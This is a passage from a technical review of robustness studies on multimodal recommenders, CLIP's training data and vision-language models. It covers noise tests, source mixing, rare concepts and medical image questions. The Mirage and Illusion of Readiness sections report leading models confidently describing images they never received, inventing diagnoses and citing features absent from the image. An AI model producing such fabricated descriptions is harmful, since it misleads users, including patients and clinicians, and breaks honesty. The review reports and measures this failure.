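With 30% of the images shuffled, Recall@20 fell by 10.6% for OrthoRec and 11.6% for LGMRec, which both rely heavily on images. FREEDOM, which gives images a weight of only 0.1, lost at most 0.8%, and LayerGCN, which uses no images, lost nothing. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model's stability under this noise shows how little it relies on images, not how well it tolerates bad ones. LayerGCN's Recall@20 was still 0.020 to 0.033 below OrthoRec's at every level of noise.

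Other experiments support this explanation. In *Does Multimodality Improve Recommender Systems as Expected?*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed images and text separately from FREEDOM on the baby products. Its Recall@10 fell from 0.0627 to 0.0622 without images and to 0.0501 without text. When Li shuffled both images and text for up to half the products, FREEDOM's accuracy clearly declined. The same model can therefore look robust or fragile depending on which content the tester damages. A noise test is more informative when testers also run a version of the model without that content, and this check is useful for vision-language models too.

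Some tests also add too little noise to challenge a model. If a tester shuffles the images of 10% of products, and all products are equally popular, a model that never recommends those products again loses only about 10% of its hits directly, so a loss of 1% or 2% may be a large share of the possible damage. Shuffling images within one department is also a mild test, since a pram gets the image of another baby product. Neither study tested images that sellers had chosen to mislead buyers, and Liu and colleagues leave naturally occurring errors to future work.

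Li proposes repairing mismatches before training. The method learns item embeddings from the log alone, finds the images and texts that best match each embedding, and blends them with the item's original content. This made FREEDOM and VBPR, an older model, more accurate when content was shuffled. It often helped on unaltered data too, which suggests the ordinary catalogue already contains some errors. But Li set one of the method's parameters from the true share of shuffled items, which a shop would have to estimate.

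The repair assumes that the log is reliable. Li instead added or deleted up to 15% of the interactions in the baby products log, then tried to clean it by using LightGCN to add likely interactions or remove unlikely ones. This cleaning helped on the original log, but it sometimes lowered accuracy on the damaged log because LightGCN had learned from the same damaged data.

### Do images and text help at all?

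Robustness to bad content matters only if good content improves recommendations. Zhou and colleagues examined 41 papers on multimodal recommenders from 2019 to 2024 and found working code and available data for only 12. They tested 19 models, including some whose original data were unavailable, against simple methods that use only the log. The table compares Recall@10 for UserKNN, the kind of nearest-neighbour method described at the start, with that of the best multimodal model, MGCE.

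| Dataset | UserKNN | MGCE | Multimodal models that beat UserKNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby products (Amazon) | 0.058 | 0.072 | 10 of 19 |
| Taobao, online shopping | 0.058 | 0.061 | 2 of 15 |
| DY, short videos | 0.295 | 0.306 | 1 of 19 |

The Taobao row omits four models whose training did not converge. All three tests split the interactions at random, so they allow temporal leakage and do not show how the models would compare on later data.

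A multimodal model can also beat UserKNN for reasons unrelated to images or text. Zhou and colleagues checked this by running the models without content. On the baby products, all 19 models became less accurate, and MGCE's Recall@10 fell from 0.072 to 0.061. To the extent that this comparison is fair, content accounted for about four-fifths of MGCE's lead over UserKNN (0.0113 of 0.0144). On the short videos, ten of the 19 were more accurate without content.

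Whether text or images help more depends on the product. On the baby products, 17 of the 19 models did better with text alone than with images alone. Zhou and colleagues conclude that images matter more for short videos, but the evidence is weaker, since only 11 of the 19 models did better with images alone. The three strongest models, MGCE, MGCL and MCLN, make a separate prediction from each source and then combine the predictions, while the others merge the sources earlier. Three models are too few to establish that this design explains their stronger results, and MGCE's results may also reflect that it accounts for popularity.

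Content helped most where the log had few interactions. MGCE's lead over UserKNN was largest for users with the fewest interactions, and MGCE also beat UserKNN on items with fewer than 40 interactions. UserKNN did well on popular products such as nappies, which have plain photographs but long purchase records. Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with LayerGCN, which uses no images or text and almost never retrieved items with five or fewer training interactions.

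Longer lists also favoured multimodal models. On the baby products, MGCE's lead over UserKNN in recall grew from 15% for a single recommendation to 34% for a list of 100, while LGMRec went from 4% behind to 22% ahead. Zhou and colleagues infer that content helps more when a platform gathers candidates than when it later ranks them. But they varied only the length of the list and did not test a system with separate stages.

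If content matters most for items with few recorded interactions, a missing description or wrong photograph should most harm recommendations of new and rarely bought products. An average over all users can hide this harm because popular products account for most of the hits.

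## Experiments that retrain CLIP on different data

Researchers have also retrained image-text models on altered data, mostly to explain why CLIP proved much more robust in 2021 than classifiers trained on ImageNet. Years of work on training methods had hardly made those classifiers more robust. CLIP differed from them in several ways at once, so the comparison did not show which difference made it more robust.

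Most of the experiments use test sets based on ImageNet's classes:

- ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected in nearly the same way as the originals.
- ImageNet-R contains renditions such as paintings and sculptures.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches.
- ObjectNet shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.
- ImageNet-A contains photographs that a standard classifier got wrong.

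### Effective robustness

Raw scores on these sets can mislead, because a classifier that improves on ImageNet usually improves on the shifted sets too. Effective robustness corrects for this:

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ordinary(f)).

The two terms are model f's accuracy on the shifted set and on ImageNet. The curve β is fitted to many ImageNet-trained models and gives their typical accuracy on the shifted set for a given ImageNet accuracy. Most ImageNet-trained models lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNet-V2, so one with 75% on ImageNet should score about 63%. CLIP models lose about 6 points, so one with 75% on ImageNet would score about 69%, and its effective robustness would be about 6 points. An ImageNet-trained model with 81% on ImageNet could also reach 69%, but its effective robustness would still be zero.

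OpenAI's own tests gave a first clue to the cause. When its researchers trained a classifier on CLIP's image features using ImageNet's labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. Fitting this last step alone to ImageNet removed almost all of the effective robustness.

### Images, captions or training method

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible explanations for CLIP's robustness to changes in data: the size of its training set, the kinds of images in it, the captions, the text prompts used in testing, and the training method, which matches images with captions.

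Isolating the effect of the captions required images with both a caption and a class label. Many ImageNet photographs come from Flickr, and the researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. They then trained one model to match these images with their text, as CLIP does, and another to predict the images' class labels. On most shifted test sets, the two models had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's text network, already trained on 400 million image-text pairs, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

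Fang and colleagues also ran the opposite test, training without a language model on YFCC-15M, a dataset of 14.8 million Flickr images with English text that produces robust CLIP models. They started with a network that had learned from the images alone, by matching altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose text named exactly one ImageNet class, using only that class as the label. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, while a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. For both models, average accuracy on the shifted sets was about 53% of ImageNet accuracy.

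Neither prompts nor the training method explained the difference. In over a hundred trials with different prompts, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell sharply, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Other methods that learn by comparing images showed little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues did not vary the size of the training set themselves, but they cite earlier experiments in which training on random subsets changed accuracy without changing effective robustness.

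The remaining explanation is the kinds of images in the training set. The case against captions is a little weak, because the captioned ImageNet model reached only 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on sketches, which left little room for captions to show a benefit. The labels in the YFCC test also came from a search of the captions, so the experiment removed the language model but kept some of the information in the text. A larger uncertainty is why more diverse images would help. Variety might teach a model to handle unfamiliar pictures, or the web might simply contain many pictures like those in the tests.

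### Mixing sources

*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) compared six data sources by training CLIP models on each and testing them on four of the shifted sets. The models from all six sources were about equally robust on ImageNet-V2, but their robustness differed on the other sets.

| Dataset | Where the pairs come from | Pairs | Clear advantage on |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 15 million | none reported |
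| LAION | web pages | 15 million | ImageNet-R |
| Conceptual Captions | web pages | 12 million | ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps | Reddit | 12 million | ObjectNet |
| Shutterstock | a stock-photo site | 15 million | ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 5 million | none reported |

A model trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION had an effective robustness between those of models trained on 15 million pairs from each source alone. Using all 30 million pairs gave the same result, and changing the proportions moved robustness smoothly from one source's level to the other's. Averaging the outputs of models trained separately on the two sources also matched the robustness of a model trained on the mixture. A developer can therefore estimate how a new source would affect robustness without retraining on all the data.

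A simple mathematical model explains why the mixture matters and the number of pairs does not. It has two classes and a linear classifier, and each input is a class signal plus noise. As the number of examples and the number of input dimensions grow together, Nguyen and colleagues showed that

Φ⁻¹(acc_shifted) ≈ s · Φ⁻¹(acc_ordinary), with s = (cos(θ₂, θ) · ρ₂) / (cos(θ₁, θ) · ρ₁).

Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. θ is the direction that separates the classes in the training data, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the corresponding directions in the ordinary and shifted test data. ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how clearly the classes stand out from the noise in each test set. The number of training examples affects both accuracies but cancels out of s.

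Suppose s is 0.5. A model with 84% ordinary accuracy (one standard deviation) has 69% accuracy on the shifted data. If more data raises its ordinary accuracy to 98% (two standard deviations), its shifted accuracy rises to 84%. This is exactly the gain that ordinary accuracy predicts, so effective robustness stays the same. Mixing two data sources gives a θ between the two original directions, which puts s between the two original slopes.

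A mixture of sources is less robust than the best source for a given shift but more robust than the worst, so mixing may be sensible for a developer who does not know which shift to expect. Most of the experiments used at most 15 million image-text pairs, while CLIP was trained on 400 million, so the finding may not hold at that scale. However, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports a similar pattern for larger models. Those trained on OpenAI's data and on LAION differed in how robust they were to changes in visual factors such as shape and pattern, and neither source was always better.

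### Drawings in the training data

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed sketches and paintings from CLIP's training data to test whether the model handles such images because it was trained on them (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They started with about 200 million LAION image-text pairs, after removing near-duplicates. They labelled 19,000 images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether the image kept fine texture, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They kept only the images that the classifiers sorted with high confidence, at 98% precision on validation data, which left one set of 57 million natural images and another of 16 million renditions. At least 7.9% of the LAION images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's.

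They then trained CLIP models from scratch, each on 57 million pairs, and cleaned the test sets in the same way. The table gives average accuracy over five test sets of natural images and seven of renditions.

| Training data | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
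| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, its accuracy on them fell by more than half. The drop was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million image-text pairs.

Lack of exposure to the style best explains why the first model did worse on renditions. Sorting the images also removed many ambiguous ones, such as collages and pictures of text, but a narrower dataset in general is an unlikely cause, because the two mixtures lacked those images too and the models trained on them still did well on renditions. The first model had also learned the objects, since it was the most accurate of the four on natural images.

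Exposure is only part of the explanation. The model trained only on natural images still recognised some renditions, and on the shifted sets of photographs it was as robust as models trained on ordinary LAION data and more robust than ImageNet classifiers. Models that had seen more natural images also needed fewer renditions to reach a given score. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite later work in which richly worded captions seemed to add some robustness. They recommend a mix of renditions and natural images, but the best range is 1:3 to 1:1 in the text and 1:1 to 3:1 in a figure caption, so only equal shares fall within both ranges.

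### Distortions that are rare on the web

The same problem affects tests that use distorted images. The standard test, ImageNet-C, adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts to ImageNet photographs. These distortions were unfamiliar to models trained on clean photographs, but blurred and badly compressed images are common on the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found examples in LAION just by searching for the names of the distortions. A model may therefore score well on ImageNet-C only because it has already seen similar distortions in training.

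The researchers designed six replacement distortions that rarely occur online and applied each at five strengths to photographs from 16 broad classes, such as dogs, boats and chairs. To check that the distorted photographs were still recognisable, they fine-tuned a large model from the CLIP family on images with the same distortions. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 99.8% on undistorted photographs.

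| Distortion | What happens to the photograph | Accuracy before | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | small pictures of similar colour replace its tiles | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | bent vertical line segments replace the image | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | segments and colours shift, with horizontal lines on top | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | squares of a grid become brighter or darker in turn | 88.2% | 97.8% |
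| Geometric shapes | overlapping shapes cover parts of it | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | patches of other images cover parts of it | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The scores after fine-tuning show that the distorted pictures kept enough information, so the low scores beforehand came largely from unfamiliarity with the distortions. The fine-tuned scores should not be treated as targets, because a model that trains on the test distortions no longer faces a shift. LAION-C was also further from LAION than ImageNet-C was (about 70 against 40) by a standard measure of distance between image sets. That measure used features from a CLIP-trained model, so it is not fully independent of the models under test.

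Li and colleagues tested 58 models and 19 people. The people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class. The best model and the best person did about equally well on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, although people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. The best model did much better than the best person on the other three distortions. This comparison somewhat favours the models, because the best model was picked from a larger group and people might do better with more time. Models and people also tended to fail on different pictures. On a scale where 1 means identical mistakes and 0 means no more overlap than chance, their agreement ranged from 0 to 0.4.

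In the experiment with drawings, models trained on web data do much worse on a style that researchers have removed from their training data. The results on LAION-C limit this finding, because the best of these models can still handle some distortions they have probably never seen.

### The age of the data

Old data lack pictures of new things, however varied the source. To measure the effect, Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023), in *TiC-CLIP*, dated 12.7 billion image-text pairs from 2014 to 2022 by the month a web archive first recorded each pair. For each year, they built a test of how well a model matches images with their captions. OpenAI's CLIP models, whose data end in 2020, did about 8% worse on pairs from 2021–2022 than newer models from OpenCLIP, an open project that trains models in the same way. But the two groups were about equally robust on ImageNet and its usual shifted sets.

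The two groups of models behind the 8% gap differ in the source of their training data as well as its age. The newer models were trained on data from the same web archive as the test, so the shared source may explain part of the gap. Age probably explains much of it, because OpenAI's models did markedly worse on data from 2021–2022 than on data from 2014–2016 while the newer models held steady, and the gap was widest for captions that mentioned Covid-19. How fast a model becomes outdated depends on what it has to recognise, and the gap was far smaller when models only had to name ImageNet objects, at about 1% overall and 4% for motor vehicles. There was no comparable drop on Flickr data.

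Garg and colleagues then compared ways to keep a model current as each year's data arrive. Retraining from scratch on all the data collected so far takes more compute each year. If the first year takes C, the second takes 2C, and seven years take C + 2C + … + 7C = 28C. Continuing from the latest model and replaying all the old data along with the new data takes C each year, or 7C in total, a quarter as much. Two smaller datasets had only four steps, so the totals were 10C and 4C, which is the 2.5-fold reduction in the paper's headline result.

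The method that used less computation came close to full retraining on the dated tests. On the second-largest version of the main dataset, its ImageNet accuracy was 48.9%, against 53.6% for retraining from scratch. Some extra computation raised this to 53.0%, and the total was still 2.7 times less than for retraining.

Replaying old data mainly prevents forgetting. On the same dataset, models that continued training on new data alone scored 52.6% on pairs from earlier years, while models that also replayed all the old data scored 62.1%. On pairs from later years, the two scored almost the same (41.1% and 41.2%). Replaying only as much old data as new, drawn equally from all past years, kept the score on earlier years at 60.9%. A developer whose retention rules limit how much old data it may keep would therefore lose little by replaying a sample.

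Filtering can also skew a dataset towards older data. Developers often use an existing CLIP model to discard pairs whose text doesn't seem to fit the image, and a model from 2020 may score a picture of something new as a poor match. In preliminary checks, one such filter favoured earlier years. Models trained on the data it selected did 6% better on the standard tests but over 5% worse on the time-stamped ones, so a developer who used only the standard tests would have chosen the wrong filter for new data.

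More recent work on text suggests the same pattern. *TiC-LM* (2025) provides a similar benchmark for language models. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that three large collections of web text changed steadily over time, and that models did worse the further the test period was from the training period. Performance fell more when models were trained on the past and tested on the future than the reverse. This is unsurprising, since documents often mention earlier events but cannot mention later ones. The effect may differ in size for images.

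### Rare concepts

Even data from the right year may contain very few pictures of a particular thing. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts from common tests appeared in five training sets. They counted an image only if its caption named the concept and an image-tagging model also found it in the picture. They compared these counts with the performance of ten CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models.

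Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples, so each equal gain needed several times more examples than the last. For instance, if a tenfold increase adds 10 points, a model trained on 100 pictures needs 900 more to gain 10 points, another 9,000 to gain the next 10, and another 90,000 to gain 10 more.

Models might score badly on rare concepts because those concepts are hard to recognize, not because they are rare. A wormsnake, for example, is difficult to tell from other snakes however many photographs a model has seen. Two further experiments partly address such doubts. The trend held without the 50 million training images that most resembled the test images, so near-copies do not explain it. It also held for models trained on 30 million artificial image-text pairs with a different mix of common and rare concepts, where a concept's rarity in training matched its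 rarity on the web less closely. But the published curves average many concepts at each frequency, so they are little help in judging any single concept.

More than two-thirds of the concepts were very rare in every training set. Largely the same concepts were rare in each, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97, so switching from one web collection to another would not fill most of the gaps. Udandarao and colleagues gathered 130,000 test images of 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on these images than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points, although choosing among 290 classes should be easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000. In the larger models, each additional point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as models improved.

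### Homes in poorer countries

A concept can also be common in the data but appear in only some of its forms. Researchers can test for this with Dollar Street, a set of household photographs from families with different incomes around the world. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) found that one CLIP model's accuracy dropped by 25.7% from high-income to low-income homes, even when the model was counted as correct if any of its top five guesses was right. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023) reports that the dataset's creators observed that homes differ more by income than by country. Adding photographs from more countries might then do little if they all came from well-off households.

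Photographs from poorer homes could be harder for any model, so the drop in accuracy alone does not show that the training data caused it. *No Filter* (2024) provides better evidence by changing the data. Developers commonly keep only image-text pairs with English text, and this filter reduced accuracy most on images from low-income and non-Western households. Removing it lowered scores on ImageNet and other tests dominated by Western images but raised scores on images from the rest of the world.

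Filtering captions by language changes the images in a dataset as well as the text. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) points out that photographs of a stove look very different depending on whether their captions are in English, so an English-only filter removes some kinds of stove from the data. The paper also warns that filters based on CLIP tend to favour English pairs even when they aren't meant to select for English.

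### What more data can add

If a source contains any rare concepts or images of poorer homes, a large enough sample will include more of them. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, in many languages, and random samples of 10 billion and 1 billion. Every model processed 100 billion examples in training, with pairs repeated for the smaller datasets, so differences in computation cannot explain the results. The table shows results for the largest model, and lower values are better in every row.

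| Measure | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on ImageNet | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Error in guessing where a Dollar Street photograph comes from | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| Error in naming the object in a Dollar Street photograph | 50.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% |
| Accuracy gap between income groups on Dollar Street | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |

The last tenfold increase in data barely helped on ImageNet but clearly improved guesses about where a photograph came from. Wang and colleagues conclude that data on this scale are vital for inclusive systems. For household objects, however, the error fell by only 1.2 points. The gap between income groups hardly changed, narrowing slightly in their smallest model and widening slightly in the middle one.

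Changing the mix of training data was a more efficient way to help underrepresented groups. Seven languages, including Telugu and Swahili, together made up 0.8% of the pairs. Raising each language's share to 1% considerably improved image search in those languages, with only a slight loss in the common ones. By contrast, a model trained on 5 billion pairs filtered with CLIP did best on Western tests but worse on tests of cultural diversity than a model trained on an unfiltered English sample of the same size.

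More data therefore helps mainly by adding examples of things the source already contains. It raises accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images, but a larger sample of photographs would still contain no drawings, and a larger sample from 2020 would still contain nothing from 2022. The evidence is strongest for coverage, because removing renditions from the training data lowered the score and putting them back restored it. The evidence on source mix is also experimental but comes mostly from small models. The best-known figure for the effect of date compares models that differed in more than their age.

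## Stress tests of vision-language models

CLIP has to process a picture to name what is in it, but a vision-language model that answers questions can also get the answer from the wording of the question. A high score on ordinary data may therefore be weak evidence of how the model handles images. Researchers test this by damaging the picture, removing it, or adding something misleading.

### Damaged pictures

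*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models of 4 to 30 billion parameters from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. It altered images in 49 ways, applying 42 of them at three strengths and the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, at only one, for a total of 133 settings. The multiple-choice questions came from MMBench, where most are about what is visible, and MMMU-Pro, where they are expert-level problems with ten options. The main results cover the nine models that answered without first writing out their reasoning.

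Most alterations did little harm. On MMBench, only 58 of the 1,197 combinations of model and setting lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. But how bad a picture looks to a person did not reliably predict how much accuracy fell. On average, the mildest level of "glass blur", which scrambles neighbouring pixels as textured glass does, lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, while darkening a picture to a tenth of its brightness lowered it by 1.6. In another table in the paper, the Qwen models lost 4.0 points from darkening, which is hard to reconcile with that average but still less than the 7.0 points they lost from mild glass blur.

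The table shows the average loss on MMBench, in points, for two of the families.

| Alteration | Qwen, mild | Qwen, strong | InternVL, mild | InternVL, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging the image | 2.3 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 30.6 |
| Warping it like rubber | 0.8 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 26.3 |
| Grain, as in low light | 0.6 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 12.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 7.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

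Strong enlargement was the worst setting on MMBench for every model and lowered scores by 26 to 34 points. Glass blur did less harm as its strength increased. The listed strengths differ only in how much the method smooths the image, so stronger smoothing may partly hide the scrambled pixels, in which case the "mild" setting was misnamed.

Turning the picture upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, inverting its colours by 10.1 and mirroring it by 6.9. Some of the drop from mirroring may come from correct answers being marked wrong, because mirroring can change the right answer to a question about left and right, and the answer key stayed the same.

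A stronger setting did less harm than a weaker one in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. Saxena and colleagues conclude that visible severity does not reliably predict difficulty. The MMMU-Pro figure is weak evidence for this, because they used only a fifth of the questions and many of the losses were only a few answers.

### What the picture contributes

The same drop in accuracy matters more if the picture was contributing little to begin with. Saxena and colleagues therefore also ran each model without images and defined

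visual gain = accuracy with the original image − accuracy without an image,

relative corruption error = (drop in accuracy ÷ visual gain) × 100%.

For example, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 90.2% of MMBench questions correctly with images and 42.0% without, so its visual gain was 48.2 points. Strongly enlarging the images lowered its accuracy by 30.2 points to 60.0%. The relative corruption error is 30.2/48.2 = 63%, so the enlargement removed nearly two-thirds of the benefit of having the image.

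The average visual gain was 46.7 points on MMBench but 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so a loss of 6 points is about an eighth of the gain on MMBench and half on MMMU-Pro. If the loss exceeds 100% of the visual gain, the model would do better with no picture at all. The smallest Qwen model lost 7.4 points on MMMU-Pro against a visual gain of 7.1, but the difference amounts to only one or two questions.

### Medical questions without the picture

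In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from two sets of diagnostic questions, named after the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. Each question combines a short case description with one or more images, such as scans or photographs of skin. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.89% to 67.56% on NEJM but only from 86.59% to 82.91% on JAMA. The table shows five of the six models, leaving out DeepSeek-VL2, which scored much lower throughout.

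| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% | 80.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |

A model can legitimately score well without images when the case description is enough for a diagnosis. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the images because it usually declined to answer, which is the better response when a needed image is missing.

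Three further tests looked for the clues behind these lucky answers:

- **Shuffling the options.** Without images, GPT-5 fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, which suggests that it partly relied on the order of the options. The evidence is thin, because the difference is ten questions and o4-mini's score did not change.
- **Replacing wrong options with options from other questions.** Without images, GPT-5's score fell steadily to 20% as the number of replacements rose from none to four. The original wrong options had therefore helped it guess. With images, its score rose to 90.9%, probably because the new options were easy to rule out.
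- **Swapping the image for one that matches a wrong option.** On 40 questions, GPT-5 scored 83.3% with the original images and 51.7% with the new ones, for which a different answer was correct. Gu and colleagues attribute the drop to learned pairings of images and answers, though they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder. GPT-5 also chose the new correct answer about half the time, so it was not simply ignoring the image.

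In a sixth test, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the accuracy of every model except o4-mini. In manual checks, some correct answers came with explanations that described features that were not in the image.

Models may also fail to report that an image is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without supplying the images. The leading models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. When inventing diagnoses, Gemini 3 Pro gave diseases more often than normal findings. A failed upload could therefore produce a false report of melanoma instead of an error message.

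Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without seeing the image. This left about a quarter of the questions in each of three sets. On microscopy questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The procedure exaggerates the weakness because it keeps only questions that all three models got wrong from the text alone, including some whose wording points to a wrong answer.

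### Distracting details

A clear image can also mislead a model. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, added true but irrelevant details to 506 images, mostly from tests of mathematics and expert knowledge. For example, an edit might add an unrelated sales figure beside a chart. An image generator made most of the edits, and people checked that the right answer stayed the same.

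Sun and colleagues compared six reasoning models with the ordinary models that share their design to test whether training a model to reason at length makes it easier to distract.

| Model | Type | Original image | With distraction | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ordinary | 80.0% | 73.7% | 6.3 |
| MMR1 | reasoning | 83.4% | 75.3% | 8.1 |
| OpenVLThinker | reasoning | 82.2% | 69.4% | 12.8 |
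| Qwen3-VL-8B | ordinary | 84.8% | 83.6% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | reasoning | 85.0% | 81.0% | 4.0 |

When the distraction was present, all six reasoning models lost more accuracy than their non-reasoning counterparts, and all but MMR1 ended up less accurate than those counterparts. Common image damage such as blur and noise, applied to the same 506 images, did not put the reasoning models at a similar disadvantage, so their extra losses do not come from a general weakness with altered images.

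GPT-5 mentioned the added detail in 53% of its wrong answers but only 9% of its right ones. This suggests that the detail distracted the model because the model used it as evidence. It does not prove this, since a model may also mention more of what is in the picture when it is already likely to get a question wrong.

### Changes to the picture or the text alone

Users' wording can change while their pictures stay the same, or the reverse. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Majorization-Guided Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models under Modality-Specific Shift*, studied these cases separately in an image classifier based on CLIP. The classifier has an image branch and a text branch, each of which scores every class, and it combines them as

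combined score = α × image score + (1 − α) × text score.

Suppose the right answer is "cat". The text branch scores "cat" 2 points above "dog", but the image branch scores "dog" 1 point above "cat". If the image branch has weight α and the text branch 1 − α, "cat" leads by 2(1 − α) − α = 2 − 3α, so the classifier outputs "dog" once α exceeds 2/3. If damage to the picture widens the image branch's gap to 4 points, the classifier outputs "dog" once α exceeds 1/3. The right weights therefore depend on which input has changed.

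Test-time adaptation updates a model on unlabelled new data, as DT3OR does for recommenders. One common method makes small updates that reduce the *entropy* of the predictions, −Σ p log p, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on one class. Moving from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.1) lowers the entropy even if the favoured class is wrong, so the updates can make the model more confident in its mistakes. DT3OR sharpens its predictions in a similar way and carries the same risk.

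This method raised accuracy from 25.5% to 26.4% when Chen and colleagues damaged only the ImageNet images, but lowered it from 58.0% to 55.4% when they altered only the text describing the classes. In a separate test with altered text, 46.5% of all predictions were wrong and more confident than before the update. A platform that used confidence to decide which answers need human review would miss many of these errors.

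The paper's own method, MG-MTTA, tracks how far each branch's predictions have drifted from their recent pattern and shifts weight away from the branch that has drifted more. It reached 66.5% with altered text. With the strongest text changes, the unadapted model fell to 25.5%, but MG-MTTA still reached 65.9%, probably because it moved most of the weight to the undamaged image branch. With both inputs altered, it scored 26.3%, less than the 29.3% of BATCLIP, an older method.

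MG-MTTA also reduced the share of predictions that were both wrong and more confident than before from 46.5% to 28.2%. Most of this improvement came from a drop in errors, from 56.0% to 34.5% of predictions. About four in five of the remaining errors were still more confident than before, much as with the entropy method. These tests cover only classification, so they don't show how large the effect would be in models that write answers.

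Testing image and text inputs separately can underestimate the risk when both are damaged. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) tested four open models that received an image together with retrieved documents. Their accuracy was 92.5% to 94.2% with good inputs and 41.3% to 59.9% under stress. For every model, blurring the image and adding misleading documents at the same time lowered accuracy by more than the sum of the two separate losses. The limit on effective mutual information, which has separate terms for image and text, does not rule this out because it does not apply to accuracy.

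### Do newer and larger models outgrow these failures?

Many of the models in these tests are small or old, so their failures might disappear as models improve. Newer generations perform better on several of the tests. On the NEJM questions that require an image, GPT-4o scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 66.3%. Distracting details lowered GPT-4o's score by 7.5 points and GPT-5's by 3.6. Gu and colleagues also found modest gains across generations under their stricter tests.

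*Mirage* contains more evidence of progress than its summary suggests. Asadi and colleagues report that four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images, averaged over six question sets. For three of these sets, they also report how many questions each of three models answered correctly without images, which lets readers calculate visual gain.

| Question set | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with / without image | Visual gain | Gemini 3 Pro, with / without image | Visual gain |
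|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, expert knowledge | 68.0% / 49.6% | 18.4 | 81.0% / 44.6% | 36.4 |
| MedXpertQA, medicine | 65.9% / 49.2% | 16.7 | 77.8% / 37.9% | 39.9 |
| MicroVQA, microscopy | 63.5% / 44.9% | 18.6 | 68.8% / 32.1% | 36.7 |

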